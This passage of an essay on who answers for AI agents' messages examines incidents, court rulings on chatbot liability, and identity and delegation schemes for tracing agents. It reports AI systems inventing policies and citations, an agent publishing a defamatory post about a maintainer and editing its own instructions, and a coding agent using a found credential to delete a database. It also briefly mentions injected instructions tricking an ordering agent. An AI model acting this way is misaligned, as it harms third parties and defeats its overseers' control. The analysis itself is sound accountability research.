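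Cursor denied the policy on Reddit three hours later, dev.ua reports. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised and attributed the episode to an AI hallucination and a bug in how login sessions were handled, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

An AI system produced the message. It presumably had a standing instruction to answer customers' questions, and nobody seems to have told it to announce a policy. The company quickly and publicly took responsibility for the message.

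But Sam's message was easy for Cursor to answer for, because it announced a restriction and customers were better off once Cursor disowned it. If Ana's company disowns the promise to buy 500 panels, the supplier is worse off, and courts have had to decide harder disputes like this. Cursor's customers also got their answer only after the complaint had spread on Reddit. In an undated thread on Cursor's forum, *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, a user complains of getting AI replies from every address the company lists. The advice in the thread is to ask explicitly for human review, which may take a few more emails.

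### The Deloitte report

The Deloitte case resembles Ana's approved draft more than her unprompted email, because staff used AI tools and then reviewed the output. Wang and colleagues code it as low autonomy and use it as an example of another mode, in which an error goes undetected.

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the IT system behind its automated welfare penalties. The final report is dated 4 July 2025. A journalist told the department on 22 August, in an email it later released (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), that the report cited works that didn't exist. These works included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither was real. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation from a "Justice Davis". The judge's name was Davies, and the report attributed the quotation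 to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that had no such paragraphs.

Other emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that an official went through the footnotes before the report was final. She listed broken links and missing page numbers as formatting issues. After the scandal, a reviewer did the kind of check that can find an invented book, going through the citations one by one and marking each as accurate or in need of review.

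#### Two uses of AI

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed to one use of AI, a set of ChatGPT-based tools for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. They gave the tools a source list, the draft citations and a prompt to complete the citations according to a style guide. The prompt is known only in this outline, but it wasn't a request to invent anything. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

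Wang and colleagues attribute the fabrications to a "GPT-4o tool chain", which seems to merge the two uses. The confusion is understandable, since MyAssist also runs on OpenAI models. But the distinction matters for accountability, because the client had consented to AI for the code and not for the citations.

The employment department replied on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never told it that AI caused them. The department also noted that Deloitte had admitted its staff hadn't followed the firm's own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

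Deloitte sent a revised report on 26 September. Its covering letter mentions adding the agreed code-analysis tools to the methods section, but not the tools used on the citations. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI. A reader who had heard about the fake references would naturally assume that this use had caused them, but according to Deloitte, the errors came from the AI tools used on the citations. In October, Deloitte didn't respond when reporters asked whether AI had generated the errors (Newsday, 2025), although it had told the Department of Finance a month earlier that AI had generated them.

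#### Who answered

Nobody doubted that Deloitte was accountable for the report, since it had a contract, a named client and a payment at stake. Its chief executive apologised in a letter on 14 October and took responsibility for the firm's failure to follow appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the September letter, which presented the review as having followed the firm's policies but missed some errors. The client knew from the start that Deloitte was responsible, but had to press for an accurate explanation of what had happened.

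### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each contribution, and because the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post about him (Willison, 2026).

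The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it combined research into his past contributions with invented details. He was a real person, unlike the target of the staged defamation in *Agents of Chaos*. He estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

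#### What wrote the post

The agent's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. Shambaugh takes this pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence that nobody told it what to write. The same limit applies to Li's study of timing on Moltbook.

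Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates, but he had looked at the evidence more closely than most people.

#### What the operator said

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent told the operator about a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

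The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, though the denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. After people complained, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional".

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The agent may therefore have written some of the instructions behind the post.

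If the operator's account is true, the post came partly from a standing instruction and partly from the agent's own initiative. Nobody asked for an attack, but the operator had told the agent to blog and to respond to people without checking first. The operator chose not to know what the agent posted by telling it "dont ask me", so ignorance of the post is a poor excuse.

The agent's account posted a defence, arguing that a boss can correct or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to the prompt, and that the guidance had come only after the attack. Neither argument is persuasive, because the operator could have switched the agent off at any time, and the lack of earlier guidance is a reason to blame the operator more.

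#### An explanation without consequences

The agent's apology couldn't settle anything, for the same reason that a reply from Ana's agent couldn't. The operator gave an explanation and, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, an apology, which Shambaugh considered half-hearted. Shambaugh also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. But the operator chose when to appear and how much to reveal. Because the operator was anonymous, no one could check the story or impose consequences. Under Bovens's definition, volunteering information in this way falls short of accountability.

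While covering the story, the news site Ars Technica published quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, who discovered them when he read the article. The site took it down and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to be angry with. Both the article and the text it covered contained AI-generated falsehoods about Shambaugh, but only the article had a publisher and a reporter who could lose their reputations over them.

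### What the records leave out

Neither repository records how autonomous an agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve them, or whether the result could be undone. Wang and colleagues had to work out the level of autonomy from news reports. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* summarises the case in four sentences and counts three reports. It records that the bot invented a policy, but not what the company had told the bot to do when it didn't know the answer.

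The fuller accounts of the three cases still leave a good deal out.

| Case | Prompts | Permissions | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Not public | The bot could email customers, but it is unclear what information it could consult | No human behind the reply |
| Deloitte | Described by Deloitte, without the exact wording | The client had agreed to AI for code analysis only | Staff reviewed the output and missed errors |
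| Matplotlib post | A few short messages and the personality file, supplied by the operator | The agent could publish through its own GitHub account and blog | None, according to the operator |

The classification of an incident can depend on operator instructions that are missing from the record. Wang and colleagues classify the attack on Shambaugh as a boundary violation, on the grounds that the agent's task was to contribute code. But if the operator ordered the attack, which Shambaugh thinks is possible, then the agent followed its instructions and the incident was a person using software to harass someone.

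In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. Matias (2026) expects both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common. The two kinds would be hard to tell apart in a collection built from public reports.

All three cases came to light because somebody was well placed to notice. Cursor's users compared notes on a public forum, a scholar knew she hadn't written the books that the Deloitte report attributed to her, and Shambaugh already understood how OpenClaw agents worked. The timber supplier has no such advantage. If it loses a sale over Ana's email, it will probably complain to her company or call a lawyer, and the case will reach a repository only if somebody makes it public.

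## How courts and legislatures assign responsibility for what AI systems say

The supplier's lawyer needs a legal claim that fits the facts and a defendant who can pay. She doesn't have to decide whether an AI agent can make assertions. She would have to argue partly by analogy, because the best-known rulings concern chatbots that answered a question, while Ana's agent made an offer on its own initiative.

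Four kinds of claim matter most for false or unauthorised messages.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Use to the oak supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The company's words looked like a binding promise to a reasonable recipient, and the company broke it | Could recover the profit it expected |
| Negligent misstatement | The company owed the claimant a duty of care and carelessly told it something false, and the claimant reasonably relied on this and lost money | Could recover what it lost by believing the email |
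| Defamation | Someone told a third person something false that damages the claimant's reputation, usually with some degree of fault | None, because the email attacked nobody |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm, whether or not the maker was careless | Probably none, because the supplier lost only money |

The supplier can recover more in contract than for negligent misstatement if the agent offered a higher price than other buyers. Suppose the agent agreed to buy 500 panels at $100 each. The supplier turned away another buyer who had offered $80 a panel, and finally sells the wood for $60 a panel. In contract, it can claim the difference between $100 and $60, which comes to $20,000. For negligent misstatement, it can claim only the difference between $80 and $60, or $10,000, because without the email it would have sold to the other buyer.

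### Whether the promise binds the company

Courts generally judge a promise by how a reasonable person receiving it would understand it. A buyer can't get out of an order by proving that she never meant to place it. Nobody at Ana's company meant to buy 500 panels, so this rule helps the supplier.

American legislatures made rules for automated transactions long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or looked at the terms, and a program can form one with a person. The official comments describe the program as a tool and generally hold its user responsible for the results. The drafters expected that programs might one day act autonomously, and left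 courts to adapt the definition.

The company could not defend itself by saying that nobody read the email. It could still argue that the agent had no authority to buy anything. The supplier would reply with the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business is bound by someone who lacked permission if the business's own conduct made it reasonable to think that person had it. American agency law treats a program as an instrument and allows only persons to be agents. The supplier's lawyer would therefore argue that the email looked like an order from Ana, and that the company had made her appear authorised to order oak by giving her the job and the address.

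This argument is good if the company has bought 400 panels at a time before. It is much weaker if the company usually buys 20, because the seller should have called to check a sudden order for 500. If the argument succeeds, the company owes the money and Ana doesn't, since an employee who orders openly on her employer's behalf isn't normally a party to the contract.

A Chinese court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise to pay compensation. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it repeated that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it acknowledged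 the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court, which heard the case at first instance, dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025 and notes that the judgment itself isn't public, while Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao lists four reasons why the promise didn't bind the developer:

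1. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't be the developer's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The developer hadn't used the model to set or convey any intention of its own.
3. Neither common understanding nor business practice made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
4. The developer had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

The first reason can't be enough on its own, because then no automated order would bind anyone. The others fit Liang's case well, but they mostly favour the oak supplier. Ana's company used its agent to convey its intentions to suppliers, and businesses ordinarily rely on a signed order from a customer's buyer. A chatbot's offer is easier to doubt when the company behind it isn't in that line of business. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a Chinese security guard whose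 chatbot offered to sign his poetry for 100,000 yuan and proposed a date, but the signing never happened.

### Careless statements

If the court finds no contract, the supplier can still claim that the company carelessly told it something false. The best-known ruling of this kind is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip.

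Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

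Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, inferred that the airline was treating the chatbot as a separate legal person, and called this "a remarkable submission". People often attribute that claim to Air Canada itself. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for all of it, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another.

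The *Moffatt* ruling shouldn't carry too much weight, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts and it decided the case on written submissions, with Moffatt representing themselves and an employee representing the airline. In a message to other law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with only a superficial analysis of the problem. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

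The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers couldn't examine what the airline had done to prevent errors. He mainly asked why a customer should have trusted the linked page more than the chatbot, which is a question about the customer's conduct. A company with good records of how it tested its chatbot might win under the same legal standard.

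The developer in Hangzhou won largely because it could show that it had taken such precautions. According to CTILS, the court required providers to screen strictly for illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use industry-standard technical measures to improve accuracy. The developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering. Gowling WLG sums up the court's approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". CTILS adds that the court would expect more from services in fields such as healthcare or emotional companionship.

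Liang also had no evidence of a loss, whereas Moffatt had a screenshot and the price of two tickets. Liang said that the invented campus had made him miss a chance to apply, but the court found that it hadn't materially affected his decision.

Another difference is that Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, which the airline knew, while Liang's had to answer questions about anything. Ana's agent is closer to Air Canada's chatbot because "we will run out of oak in March" is a statement about her company's own warehouse. A claim against the company would depend on whether it had taken reasonable care over the stock list and the agent's settings. A company that had switched off approvals without setting any limits would struggle to show reasonable care.

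A higher court in Germany has also held a business responsible for what its chatbot said. A consumer association sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, after the company's chatbot told visitors that the two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that they didn't hold those titles. The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, records that the rest of the website had never called them specialists, so the company couldn't have found the claim by proofreading its pages.

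In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. It rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this to the result in Moffatt. The ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The consumer association had an easier task than Moffatt because it sued to stop unfair advertising, so it didn't have to show that a patient had believed the chatbot and lost money.

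Chinese courts don't give AI providers a general exemption, either. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements. The service was designed to produce false posts, so the providers could not plausibly blame the model's unpredictability.

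### False statements about other people

In defamation, the victim is usually not the person who received the message. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT summarised a lawsuit for a journalist and falsely stated that it accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). The judge initially let the case go ahead in a one-page order (Law360, *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*), but in May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

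A US judge ruled for OpenAI in Georgia radio host Walters's defamation suit partly because a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist using ChatGPT couldn't have taken its output as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be wrong, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Walters also failed to show that the journalist believed the claim, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports, and the journalist never published it.

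The judge also found neither negligence nor "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. Law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the opinion as implying that any developer who takes steps against hallucinations lacks actual malice. That would be generous to developers, since a company can take some steps and still ignore a specific complaint. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts because it came from a state trial court.

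Much of the reasoning also depends on the journalist having used ChatGPT directly. They had seen the warnings and could compare the false summary with the original document. Someone who reads an agent's email or blog post normally sees no warning from the developer. The post attacking Scott Shambaugh, for example, persuaded some of its readers, so its publisher would find it much harder to argue that no reasonable reader could believe it.

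The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, so the case set no precedent. Starbuck sued Google in October. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, had sued Google earlier that year over an AI summary shown with Google's search results.

A German court has ruled against Google over an AI overview. In LG München I (2026), a Munich publisher complained that searching for its name with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that linked it to subscription traps and other dishonest practices. The publisher said the overview had confused it with unrelated companies. It also said that Google's autocomplete suggested this search to people who typed its name, which Google did not dispute.

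The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. It took three weeks to get that far, even though everyone knew who ran the search engine.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it had to act only once somebody showed it an obvious violation. German courts had long given ordinary search engines this protection. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich court withheld it because the overview combined its sources into a new account, with claims that appeared in none of them, and because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. The court also rejected the argument that users should check the linked pages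 themselves.

On 28 May 2026, the court barred Google from repeating most of the claims, even though the overview had already changed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. According to Security Management, the court also held that AI-generated statements have no free-speech protection of their own. Google said it would appeal.

The Regional Court of Hamburg had issued a similar order against xAI in September 2025. The Grok chatbot's account on X had falsely stated that Campact, a German campaign group, was taxpayer-funded, according to heise's *LG Hamburg*. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* describes the order as a preliminary injunction against spreading that statement. Of the German cases, this one comes closest to involving an agent that publishes for itself, because the software posted the claim from its own account.

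Vetrugno adds a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle, and concludes that German courts are converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its system says. That seems right, but the Munich and Hamburg orders are interim injunctions and the Hamm ruling is under appeal. All three also order a company to stop, which in German law doesn't require proof of fault, whereas Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault. A German claimant seeking compensation would face some of the same difficulties.

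### When a signature settles who answers

Responsibility is rarely in doubt when a lawyer files invented citations. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge held two lawyers responsible for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and fined them and their firm $5,000. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without checking the cases.

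Courts continue to see filings that contain AI hallucinations. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) discusses *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery considered what consequences such a filing should have. The court could draw on other decisions in Delaware and around the country.

The lawyer's signature makes her responsible because the rules define in advance what signing means. The judge doesn't have to trace the error to a particular model or ask whether the lawyer considered the text hers, and the other side doesn't have to show that it lost money.

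Ana's name at the bottom of an email doesn't certify that she read it. The agent added her name, and no rule gives a sign-off that meaning. A company could adopt such a rule, but it would be fair only if employees had time to check what they signed.

### Suing the developer

The supplier might prefer to sue the developer, which probably has more money than a furniture company. Product liability looks attractive because it doesn't require proof that the maker was careless.

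The EU has extended this kind of liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and counts AI systems as products. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

None of this would help the oak supplier, because only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, not for a purely financial loss like a missed sale. Someone who fell ill after following a chatbot's medical advice would have a better case, but the developer could argue that the fault lay in the information, which the directive doesn't count as a product.

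The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI system's output, and to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European supplier who alleges carelessness therefore has to rely on national law, including for any help with proving it.

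The Hangzhou court declined to treat a chatbot as a product. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao reports that the court reasoned that a general-purpose AI service has no specific use or workable quality standard, and that its output isn't usually highly dangerous. The court also found that providers can't sufficiently foresee or control what the model generates, and worried that strict liability would hold back the industry. In the same article, a senior judge of the court warned of a "chilling effect" on innovation.

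The Hangzhou and Munich courts differ most on control. The Hangzhou court focused on individual outputs and concluded that, because nobody can predict them, providers should pay only if they are at fault. The Munich court focused on the system as a whole, which Google had chosen to introduce, and held Google answerable for its output. Philosophers disagree in much the same way about whether a commander controls an autonomous weapon. For deciding compensation, it seems better to focus on the whole system, because the victim controls neither the system nor its output and somebody has to bear the loss.

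American plaintiffs have tried other ways to hold software makers liable. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which cites a discrimination case against Workday, a maker of personnel software. A court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it, so Workday might be liable. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its product was defective or lacked safeguards.

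Developers and deployers also write contracts about who pays when an agent fails. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that these contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. They wouldn't bind the timber supplier either, since it never signed one. If the developer's terms make Ana's company responsible for every message, that affects how the developer and Ana's company divide the loss, and the supplier can ignore it.

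### "The AI did it" as a defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Ana's company were in California, it couldn't defeat the supplier's claim by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

AB 316 leaves other defences intact. The company may still argue that the email didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that someone else was more at fault. The statute therefore rules out the bluntest form of agency laundering, but a company can still try to blame its developer, its employee or the supplier.

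Under Colorado's 2026 rule on relative fault, each party is responsible in proportion to its share of the blame, so the outcome depends on who sets the shares and how. That could matter a good deal, because mock jurors often moved an AI system's share of the fault to the victim or the user.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wants to remove the excuse that an AI acted on its own, and to do so without a new law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when companies claimed an AI had escaped their control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

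Brinsa notes that no statute or court ruling backs Ferguson's position, though the position suggests how the FTC will approach its next case. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. The FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over recent security incidents.

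The comparison with a tool fits Ana's approved draft better than the unprompted email, where the agent did something nobody told it to do. Brinsa describes a real case from April 2026, in which a programming agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written safety rules but never exceeded the access it had. Brinsa concludes that access usually matters more than instructions, and this also seems the better argument for holding Ana's company responsible. The company hadn't told the agent to buy oak, but it had given the agent an address used for sending orders.

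In 2024, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

#### Criminal responsibility

Criminal law is harder to apply to an agent's acts because many offences require a particular state of mind. The law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing in 2026 that American hacking law fits agents badly, Zweifel-Keegan reports. An offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer. Someone who tells an agent to break into a supplier's system has that intention, as with any other software. If she only tells the agent to find the price of oak, and it breaks into the system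 to do so, a prosecutor would have trouble proving that anyone intended the break-in.

A user who clearly gives an AI agent permission to act may not have the right to give it. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into customers' Amazon accounts, PYMNTS reports. The agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The civil case is now before an appeals court.

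### What the supplier would still have to prove

When the company is known, the law removes much of the doubt about who pays. The supplier can sue Ana's company whichever version of the oak email it received, without first finding out whether Ana approved a draft, set a rule or knew nothing about the email. Her instruction may affect whether the company was careless, but the company is still the defendant.

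The supplier should also be able to prove that the email caused the loss, using something like a dated message turning the other buyer away and a record of that buyer's offer. Proving that the developer caused the loss would be much harder. The mistake began in the company's stock list, the model turned it into a purchase, and the agent software sent the email. The company and the software firms hold the records that could separate these causes. Courts can order them to hand over the records, but a $10,000 claim may not justify paying the lawyers and experts needed to interpret those records.

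Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than the philosophical debate might suggest. In negligence, courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen this kind of harm, not every detail of it. Ana's company could therefore be liable even though nobody could have predicted the figure of 500. The developer could also foresee that some of its customers' agents would make false commitments, but it has a stronger defence if it supplied an approval step that the company switched off.

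Most of these rules don't help a victim who can't find the person responsible. Shambaugh may well have had a good defamation claim over the blog post, and AB 316 would stop a defendant in California from arguing that the agent wrote it autonomously. But the operator was anonymous. Shambaugh could have asked a court to make the hosting platform reveal who held the account, but if the operator had signed up with a throwaway address, he might have paid a lawyer and learned only that address.

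## Technical ways to trace a message to a responsible person

A court order fails when it leads to a throwaway address, because nobody recorded who was behind the agent when it started work. Engineers want to create that record before the agent sends a message. They have four main tools, and each would give the oak supplier different information.

| Tool | What it adds | What the supplier could learn |
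|---|---|---|
| Disclosure label | A notice or hidden mark that AI produced the message | An AI system was involved |
| Agent identifier | A unique code for one running agent, linked to information about it | Which agent wrote, and which firm runs it |
| Authenticated delegation | A signed permission with limits | For whom the agent acts, and what it may do |
| Activity log | A record of instructions, actions and approvals | How the message came about, if the company shares the log |

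### Labels and identifiers

The simplest label is a footer, which Ana's company writes once and the agent software adds to every email. Other labels are meant for software to read. An agent visiting a website can send a "user-agent string", a short text that names the program. A watermark hides a detectable pattern in generated content, and provenance metadata attaches a statement of origin. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn that watermarks and provenance measures have reliability problems and can't establish accountability on their own. Anyone can delete a footer or copy a user-agent string, and neither has to name a person.

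Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose something more like an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident records. Their ID belongs to an "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them. For Ana's agent, the ID could work like this:

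1. When Ana starts the agent, the firm that runs it generates a code for that instance.
2. The firm attaches or links to other information, such as documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that this one creates.
3. The firm signs the ID digitally and ties it to the agent's output.
4. The supplier's software checks the signature and stores the ID with the email.
5. If there is a problem, the supplier reports the ID to the firm, which can look up the user and stop the agent.

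A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. If somebody changes the signed text, the check fails. This exposes a forged ID, but someone could still copy a genuine ID onto another agent's message, so step 3 also ties the ID to the output. Even a genuine ID can contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

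Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a scammer's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different firms, to make phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also trace the scammer through internet addresses, but more slowly.

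This works only if the scammer uses firms that issue IDs. The agent that attacked Shambaugh switched between several companies' models, so no single model company could easily have issued an ID for the whole agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could require IDs, as a telephone company might before connecting a call. A code-hosting site could do the same before an agent publishes anything. For now, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and they would still let agents without IDs use services. That is sensible for a new system, but people who don't want to be found can simply use agents without IDs.

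### A signed chain behind the oak order

The supplier can use an ID to find an agent, but the ID may not show that anyone allowed the agent to buy oak. South and colleagues address this with authenticated delegation, which builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for logging in and sharing access. With these standards, a traveller can let a calendar app read her itinerary from an airline.

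The design uses three tokens, which are small digital documents that other systems can check. Ana's identity provider, the service that logs her in, signs an ID token that describes her. An agent-ID token describes the agent. Ana signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can specify what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether she has withdrawn it.

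Suppose Ana's company uses such a system, with a mail agent that can pass work to an ordering agent:

1. On 1 February, Ana logs in and registers the mail agent.
2. She signs a permission for it to order oak from the supplier, up to 100 panels per order, until 31 March.
3. The mail agent passes the job to the ordering agent and signs a narrower permission, for up to 40 panels until 15 March.
4. On 3 March, the ordering agent emails an order for 40 panels. It attaches both permissions and signs the order with its own key.
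5. The supplier's software checks Ana's signature on the first permission and the mail agent's on the second. It then checks the order against both.

The second permission counts only if it is no broader than the first and expires no later. An order for 500 panels would fail at step 5, and the supplier would know to phone Ana.

Some permission tokens work for anyone who holds them, like a cinema ticket. NIST, the US standards agency, warned about such tokens in an August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*. If the ordering agent has to sign with its own key, a thief who copies the token can't use it.

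| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's signature on the first permission | Someone with Ana's key granted it, and nobody has changed it since | Whether Ana used the key herself, and whether her company let her grant this permission |
| The mail agent's signature on the second permission | Someone or something with that agent's key passed on part of the permission | Whether Ana expected a second agent |
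| The ordering agent's signature on the order | The order came from the holder of that agent's key, and nobody has changed it since | Whether Ana read the order, and whether its contents are true |
| Limits and dates | The order is within both permissions | Whether Ana foresaw this order, and whether the company needs the wood |

Every check would still pass if a wrong stock list led the company to buy 40 panels it doesn't need, or if someone planted instructions in an email that tricked the agent into ordering 40. The limits cap the size of each order but don't prevent mistakes. They also give the supplier better evidence than a name at the bottom of an email, so the supplier depends less on arguing that the order looked authorised.

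#### Turning an instruction into a limit

Ana's real instruction, to keep the oak deliveries on schedule, contains no limit that software could check. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate plain instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They admit that the model may mistranslate and that the user may miss the error.

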